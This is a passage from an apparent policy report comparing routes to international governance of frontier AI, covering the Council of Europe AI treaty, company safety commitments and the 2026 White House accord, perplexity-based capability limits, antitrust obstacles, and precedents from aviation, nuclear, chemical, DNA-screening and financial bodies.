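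Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the treaty's unclear coverage of private companies threatens its whole aim, because they develop so much AI. Letting each party choose how to cover companies did help countries with different legal traditions to sign, and the EU and Norway have used that choice to accept more than the minimum. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act.

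By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, three of them Council of Europe members, so it could not do so before February 2027. The EU isn't a member of the Council, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three, and none of its member states has signed separately. The three could come from the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed, including Britain and San Marino.

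### Two older treaties from the same source

The Council of Europe has opened treaties to countries outside Europe before. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, was the first binding treaty on the subject. By 2025 it had about 55 parties, including Argentina, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal, but not the United States, China or India. Under EU law, membership counts in a country's favour when the Commission decides whether data may flow there, so the treaty and EU law support each other. Updating the treaty has been difficult. A protocol to modernise it opened for signature in 2018 but still lacked the necessary ratifications in 2025.

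The Budapest Convention on cybercrime did better. About 80 states have joined, including Japan, Australia, Brazil and Nigeria, and the United States ratified in 2006. Like the AI treaty, it needed five ratifications, including three from members. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force two years and eight months later, in July 2004. At that pace the AI treaty would take effect in spring 2027.

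The United States had helped to draft the Budapest Convention, and most of it fitted American law. Members' police can also request electronic evidence from one another through a 24-hour network that non-members can't use. The AI treaty offers no comparable service, although it could. For example, access to shared reports of AI incidents would be useful to governments that have no frontier developers to question.

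Russia, China and India have not joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Russia objects to a clause that lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. Indian officials have resisted joining a treaty that India had no part in writing. New countries can be invited only if all existing parties agree. Russia instead launched the UN talks that produced the 2024 cybercrime convention.

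A treaty that starts in Europe can therefore gain members on every continent, and the United States can join when it would have to change little. China has never joined such a treaty, which is a serious limit for frontier AI because China is one of the two countries that matter most.

### When other governments hit back

The EU's most ambitious attempt to regulate conduct outside its borders concerned airlines. From 1 January 2012 every airline using a European airport had to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. The rule counted the whole flight, so an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for emissions over California and the Atlantic. Airlines got most permits free, and the European Commission estimated that the rule would add less than €2 per passenger to the cost of a flight from Beijing to Frankfurt.

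The plan looked strong by Bradford's conditions. Airlines could not give up flying to Europe, airports can't move, and the EU's highest court had ruled in December 2011 that the scheme was lawful. But other governments intervened, a possibility her conditions barely cover. China forbade its airlines to take part and held up Airbus orders worth more than $10 billion. India also told its airlines not to comply. More than 20 governments, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow in February 2012 and drew up a list of countermeasures. In November the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply.

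The Commission gave way that month and proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents. It said it wanted to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, time to agree on a global scheme. The EU has extended the exemption several times since.

ICAO adopted its scheme in 2016 and made participation voluntary for states until 2027. Airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset emissions growth above a baseline, rather than needing a permit for every tonne. Emissions stayed below the baseline while air travel recovered from the pandemic, so airlines owed nothing for 2021 to 2023. Offsets have also cost far less than European permits. Governments had discussed aviation emissions at ICAO since the 1990s with little result, so the European law probably did speed up a global agreement, though the rule they agreed on was much weaker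 than the European one.

The dispute was more about sovereignty than money, and the AI Act raises the same issue. It regulates sales in Europe, but some of its duties concern how American companies train and secure their models in the United States. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Europe also depends on American models and chips, whereas in 2012 it had an aircraft maker that rivalled Boeing. But most of the leading American developers have signed the code of practice, while American airlines went to court. A government has less reason to retaliate on behalf of companies that have already agreed to comply.

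European leaders are now looking for a global deal as well. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that rules do little without the ability to enforce them. She backed a standards body that would start in the United States and prepare the way for international standards.

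If those talks succeed, the United States may well ask Europe to suspend its own rules in favour of common ones, as the airlines' governments persuaded it to do. That concession would probably be worth making for a common duty to test models and report incidents, if the duty covered American and Chinese developers, including the models they never release. An agreement that only required what the companies already do would leave Europe with weaker rules than it has now.

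## Could the companies' own rules grow into law?

Much of what European and American laws now require of frontier developers began as the companies' own rules. In this fifth route, developers work out tests and limits, rivals adopt them, and legislatures make them compulsory. Governments with similar laws then agree on a common version. Companies can start within weeks, and they know the technology better than any ministry. But a company can drop a promise just as quickly, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the one that would have hurt its business most.

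### Why would a company bind itself?

A developer that wants to be careful loses less if its rivals have to be careful too. It may also fear that one company's accident will turn the public against the whole industry. Either reason can lead it to support a law, as DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected regulation anyway.

Companies can also use voluntary rules to make a law less likely. Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $1 billion a year. If a voluntary scheme costs $100 million and cuts that chance to 20%, the developer saves $200 million on average, twice what the scheme costs, even if the scheme makes nobody safer.

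Companies' responses to proposed laws help distinguish these motives, which are otherwise hard to tell apart. Anthropic backed California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that has campaigned against strict state laws.

### What became of the Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of severe risk the company would find intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

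In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks among the 20 that had signed the Seoul promise. Google had one, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, it took about three weeks to publish a first safety document for the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its promise, and Google denied the accusation.

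The companies' frameworks changed some of their behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model would help people with basic training make biological weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and filters, as its framework required. OpenAI took similar steps two months later. These measures cost money but didn't stop either company from selling its product.

Promises to stop fared worse. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic, one of the companies most worried about the danger, had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that a pause would not help anyone if competitors carried on, though it still promised to publish more about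 its models' risks. Barrett's model predicts this kind of retreat for a country that restrains itself alone.

California's law, in force since January 2026, makes the remaining promises harder to drop quietly. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. But each developer still decides most of what its framework contains, so it can reduce its obligations by promising less.

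### The White House accord

The federal government chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into outside systems.
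2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The last two layers go beyond what most companies had promised in Seoul. However, the auditor reports to the company's board, not a public authority, and the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open whether to turn the measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

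Congress shows little sign of writing the companies' rules into law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an impasse there and quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier proposals.

The US government has already followed voluntary company commitments with a binding requirement, then returned to a voluntary approach. Leading developers made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden in July 2023, and that October he ordered them to report safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025; a statute would have been harder to undo. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

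### What Altman and Amodei asked of governments

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked states for things companies can't provide alone. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common testing standards, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had argued that the United States should lead this work.

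Amodei also wanted a system for notifying states of incidents that matter for global security. He went further than Altman by asking for ways for states to verify each other's commitments.

Neither man proposed a level of capability at which everyone should stop. OpenAI came closer to doing so in November.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every fragment (a word or part of one) that could come next. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the fragments that actually came next. If the model always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Higher probabilities for the right fragments give a lower perplexity, so a lower score is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity,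 called loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use the measure for shared safety standards. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's private code, which the company keeps out of training, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in the score can accompany large differences in ability.

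Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September even though this did real harm to its competitive position. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

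Unlike MIRI's cap on computation, a limit on loss would not weaken as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capabilities index that Kaplan used. If companies agreed to limit only the prediction stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

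Such a limit, if set in 2023 a little beyond GPT-4, could have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through GPT-5.2, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later, and that the larger GPT-4.5 scored better than either.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text in its own way. Two models might predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one divides the page into 250 fragments and the other into 200, their average losses per fragment are 1.0 and 1.25. An outside body could fix much of this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. Deciding where to set the limit would be harder, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at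 which loss.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on loss alone. A limit that combined loss with tests of finished models would be harder to get around, and Pachocki proposed using other measurements too. The early steps of this route can also go quickly. A rival published comparable data 12 days after OpenAI did, although neither company had accepted a limit.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

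On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

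American competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued cheap engineering was unsafe, but the Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions and new regulation at once (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious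 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

Most specialists seem to think that companies can do a lot without an antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that hardly anyone favoured a special law. Many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

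Sharing test methods and incident reports is probably fairly safe legally, but agreeing on a date or a maximum capability is not. Pachocki's idea that each company should adopt the limits individually may reduce the risk, but if the companies negotiate the limits first, a court could still find that they had an agreement. European Union law has a similar ban, so American permission would not be enough.

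Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies can obey a limit set by statute without agreeing on anything among themselves. They may ask for such a law together, and the subscribers who sued over alleged antitrust violations say they don't object to that, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Competition law therefore weakens the voluntary stage of this route, but gives companies that really want a slowdown a reason to press for legislation.

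### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists are the usual example of a profession that restrained itself. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but advised against the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar official guidelines. Britain and other countries set up their own systems.

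The NIH funded much of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. It did so after Martin Cline, a doctor in California, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Companies outside the grant system followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress debated several bills but passed none, and from 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

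Biologists gave up little by waiting, because hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. Genentech was founded only in April 1976. AI developers have investors to satisfy, and no public funder pays for frontier models. A conference like Asilomar could still help define which AI experiments need which precautions, but governments would need something other than grants to enforce them.

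### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had more money at stake. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Canada's chemical association responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care. From 1988 its American counterpart required all members to follow the programme's codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning.

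Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the American programme in 2000. They used the 1987 to 1996 reports of toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and industry would normally emit, and compared each company with that norm over time.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their industry, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The association did not require outside audits and had expelled nobody for ignoring the codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions.

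Later research is less bleak. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable ones, but in a separate study they found that the programme had cut their accidents by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes headlines, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies will probably be better at preventing break-ins that embarrass them than at limiting risks that the rest of the world would bear.

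### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry built a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. That December, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every US nuclear operator joined. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at a plant before INPO grades it. Chief executives meet privately to hear how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a bad grade costs the operator money.

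Nuclear operators had good reason to care about each other's mistakes, because one more serious accident could have closed the whole industry. A 1975 US law also requires operators to help pay if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers.

INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close plants. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though stricter official rules account for part of the fall.

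After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators extended the idea to the rest of the world. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War, with Soviet and American members. Its inspections are confidential, which made it easier for operators in rival countries to let each other in. States followed in 1994 with a convention under which governments review each other's nuclear safety.

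No world regulator backs the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, its inspectors looked mainly at how operators ran their plants, and much less at whether the design could survive a rare event such as a very large tsunami. The precedent is also not a close match for AI. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing visitors their methods, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

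### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order compete with one another. In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by post, which showed how little some suppliers checked. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity.

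The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. Screening costs money and customers don't pay extra for it, so suppliers outside the consortium could offer lower prices. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

In 2024 the Biden administration decided to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The Trump administration ordered that policy revised in May 2025, and in December the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. The companies had written a usable standard within months, but 16 years later governments were still arguing about whether to require it.

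### What the successful schemes had

| Scheme | Who suffers if one member fails? | Public authority behind it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | The laboratory and possibly the public | A funding agency | Loss of grants |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The public, and the industry's reputation | Environmental regulators, but not for the codes | None in practice |
| American nuclear peer inspection | Every operator, by law | A regulator that can close plants | Higher insurance costs, closure by the regulator |
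| DNA screening | The public | Voluntary guidance until 2024 | Expulsion, but non-members can still sell |
| White House accord on AI | The public, and the industry's reputation | None | None |

In this comparison, the accord is closest to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The accord includes outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in the years that King and Lenox studied, but only the audited company can act on their findings.

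Shared liability would change that most directly. A legislature could require every frontier developer to contribute to the damages if one of them caused a disaster. Each would then have a reason to demand inspections of the others, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless developers more. Ordinary lawsuits may already affect individual companies similarly. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But no court could make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, so liability works best for moderate harms.

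Expulsion matters only if members have something outsiders need. Nvidia signed the accord, and a developer that could no longer buy its chips would be in serious trouble. But if Nvidia and the developers agreed to cut off a rival, they would risk another antitrust case. A government could lawfully impose the same penalty by making chip sales or access to its market depend on passing the audit.

The last step, from national laws to a common one, has hardly begun. All six companies that signed the accord are American. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments that also cover testing and security. WANO's example suggests that companies from rival powers can inspect each other even when their governments are not on good terms. Inspections would be harder to arrange for AI, because the American and Chinese governments treat their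 developers' methods as national secrets. The companies could start by running the same tests on models that are already public and comparing the results.

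## Could bodies that already exist do the work?

The sixth route uses organisations that already have members, staff and rules of procedure, so they can take up AI without waiting for states to write and ratify a new treaty. By December 2026 four of them had done substantial work on advanced AI, and two of the four include both the United States and China. None of that work binds developers. But in aviation, finance and food, bodies with little power to punish anyone have set standards that most countries try to meet, because those that fail to do so lose trade or investment.

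### Why use an old body?

Using an existing procedure can save years. In ICAO, the UN's aviation body, two thirds of an elected council can adopt a new standard, which takes effect unless a majority of all members object. No parliament has to vote, because states accepted this procedure when they joined. A new body such as China's WAICO has to be set up first.

An existing body also has a mandate written for another purpose. A government that dislikes a rule on AI can object that the body has no authority to make it, which is easier than arguing against the rule itself. Its voting procedure may also be a poor fit for AI. Consensus works well enough for technical matters on which every member wants an answer, but on AI it gives each member a veto.

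Existing bodies also have rival memberships, so a government that loses in one can take its proposal to another where it has more allies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) finds that this "forum shopping" can sometimes be useful. It is less useful when the two most important countries prefer different forums, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes such a split.

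### What four bodies do on AI now

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects companies' reports on how they follow it. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's 11 actions into questions, such as how a company assesses risks and reports incidents. The first round began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that promised to take part, six of them American and seven Japanese. The United States belongs to both the G7 and the OECD, and China belongs to neither.

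The OECD (2026) launched a revised version on 2 June that invites companies to update their reports every year. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so outsiders can compare companies. Reporting is voluntary for now, so a company with something to hide can decline, but a legislature could require companies to answer the questions.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, has 194 member states, including both great powers. Its AI for Good summit in July 2026 was part of a week of events that drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (ITU, 2026). These gatherings have produced little that limits anyone. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), which followed the ITU's governance meeting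 that year, lists ten general points. One is that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as models improve, but the statement includes no rule for either.

The United States helped to propose the ITU's resolution on AI in 2022. At the agency's four-yearly conference in Doha in November 2026, it wanted to bar the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. It also wanted the resolution to use Donald Trump's term, "super intelligence". China, India and Vietnam submitted a more modest joint proposal.

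CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 states signed the conference's final texts and that the agency's priorities included AI standards for security and interoperability. The ITU made the provisional texts available only to authorised users, so outsiders could not see what had happened to the American proposal.

Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write technical standards for everything from screws to medical devices. Their members are national standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones. A draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it, so no single country can block a draft. Their joint committee on AI first met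 in Beijing in 2018, with an American body as its secretariat.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems by assigning responsibility, assessing risks, monitoring the results and correcting faults. Private auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard sets no limit on what a system may be able to do, so a company could build something very dangerous and keep its certificate as long as it managed the process properly. A new standard also commonly takes about three years to develop.

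Government institutes that test AI models founded a network in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's institute, AISI, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The American institute takes an active part, and NIST (2026), the agency that houses it, said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

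The network completed its first guide in July 2026, on automated tests of language models. The guide covers how to choose tests, how to keep results comparable and how to draw out a model's best performance. The last point matters for capability thresholds because two institutes may disagree about whether a model has passed one if the first gives it better tools and more attempts. The guide doesn't set a threshold. The members plan to turn to AI agents next.

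| Body | Who belongs | United States | China | Main product on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, for the G7 | Mostly rich countries | Yes | No | Published company reports |
| ITU | 194 states | Yes | Yes | Technical standards and summits |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Yes | Yes | A certifiable standard for managing AI |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Yes | No | A guide to testing language models |

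The two bodies that deal most directly with frontier models leave China out, and the two that include China have kept to general matters. This is probably because institutes have to discuss how a model might help someone make a weapon. The Canadian institute argues for withholding some of those details even when evaluators publish their methods, and governments would be even more reluctant to share them with a rival.

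### How aviation standards got teeth

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a system for AI that borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. In Chicago, 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in about a month and signed it in December 1944. ICAO now has more than 190 members, including the United States and China.

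ICAO's council adopts standards, such as those on pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. Each state puts them into its own law, or tells ICAO where its rules differ. For decades nobody systematically checked whether states did this. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, and in 1992 the United States began to assess whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. ICAO made its own audits compulsory in 1999. Its auditors examine states rather than individual airlines, and their checks include each state's aviation laws, its licensing and how it deals with safety problems.

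ICAO can't ground flights, but each government can decide for itself to refuse flights from a country that fails to meet ICAO's minimum standards. The Chicago treaty requires states to recognise each other's licences and certificates only if the rules behind them meet those standards. Trager and colleagues point out that Chinese law contains the same condition.

Thailand went through the whole sequence, starting in early 2015, when an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers within months, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening US routes. Thailand replaced its regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

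States that fail an audit can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, since aircraft, radar and engines also improved enormously. Airlines also have more reason than AI developers to want safety rules, because passengers avoid an airline that crashes.

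### A list that scares off investors

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, and regional partner bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories.

Officials from other countries examine a state's laws and rate how well it achieves 11 practical outcomes. If they find serious weaknesses, the state usually gets about a year to make progress. After that, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Although the FATF does not ask anyone to punish these countries, banks ask more questions about payments, charge more or close accounts, because a fine from their own regulator could cost more than the business is worth.

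In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that grey-listing lowered the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The true effect may be smaller, because countries are often listed when they are already in trouble, which also frightens investors. Their method selects which of many other influences to adjust for, but it can't adjust for unrecorded ones.

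States respond to this pressure, at least on paper. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented, because launderers hide what they do. Similarly, a country could pass an excellent AI licensing law but have no official able to read a test result.

The list has included fairly important countries, such as Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, at various times between 2021 and 2025. The United States has never been on it, although assessors in 2016 gave it the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not list it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Listing a country requires consensus, and some members are friendly to Russia.

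### How voluntary food standards gained legal weight

Two UN agencies founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write standards for food safety and labelling. For three decades governments could ignore these standards without penalty. In 1995 the WTO began work, with an agreement on food safety that refers to Codex by name. If a member's rules match the Codex standard, they are presumed lawful under the agreement. A member with stricter rules must support them with a scientific risk assessment, or it may lose a trade dispute.

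Countries suddenly had more reason to contest the standards. In July 1995 Codex members voted 33 to 29 to adopt limits for growth hormones in beef, which the European Community had banned altogether. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO ruled that the Europeans had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The Europeans kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year.

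Something similar could happen with AI without a new treaty. Another WTO agreement requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and ISO and IEC standards normally qualify. If ISO and IEC adopted a standard for testing frontier models, a government that wrote the test into law could more easily defend that law against a trade complaint. Trager and colleagues think trade law probably covers AI products but admit this is debatable.

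But trade law mainly restrains governments with strict rules. It doesn't require anyone to test food, or AI. A weak international standard could even do harm, because the United States could cite it in a complaint against stricter European rules. The WTO has also lost much of its power to enforce trade rules. It has had no working appeal court since December 2019, because the United States blocks new judges. A government that loses a case can therefore prevent a final ruling by appealing.

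### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would combine these methods in a new International AI Organization, but it would still rely on national regulators and trade laws for most of its force. It would certify a country only if that country licensed three things: the development of models above a set amount of computation (they suggest 10²⁴ operations), the companies that train them, and data centres above a set size, such as 1,000 specialised chips. MIRI's draft treaty uses the same computation figure, but under this proposal a developer could exceed it with a licence.

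National regulators would inspect the companies, and the organisation would check whether each regulator had the right laws and could enforce them. This would keep foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets. A small country without experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt both bans to be certified. Suppose a member earns $200 million a year from trade with a country that has lost its certificate, and $3 billion from trade in AI with the other members. It would be foolish to risk the $3 billion to keep the $200 million. This requirement could therefore overcome the reluctance to penalise outsiders that can keep Barrett's coalitions small.

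Suppose a developer in a mid-sized country trains a large model without the required safety tests, and the organisation's auditors find that the regulator knew but had nobody who could check the developer's claims. Following the aviation precedent, the auditors would publish a warning, set a deadline and offer expert help. If nothing changed, the country would lose its certificate. Other members' laws would then automatically bar chip suppliers from delivering there and companies in certified countries from buying the model or products that depend on it. If the developer earned $2 billion a year abroad and a competent regulator cost $40 million a year, the government would have a strong reason to fund one.

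### What if the failing state is the United States?

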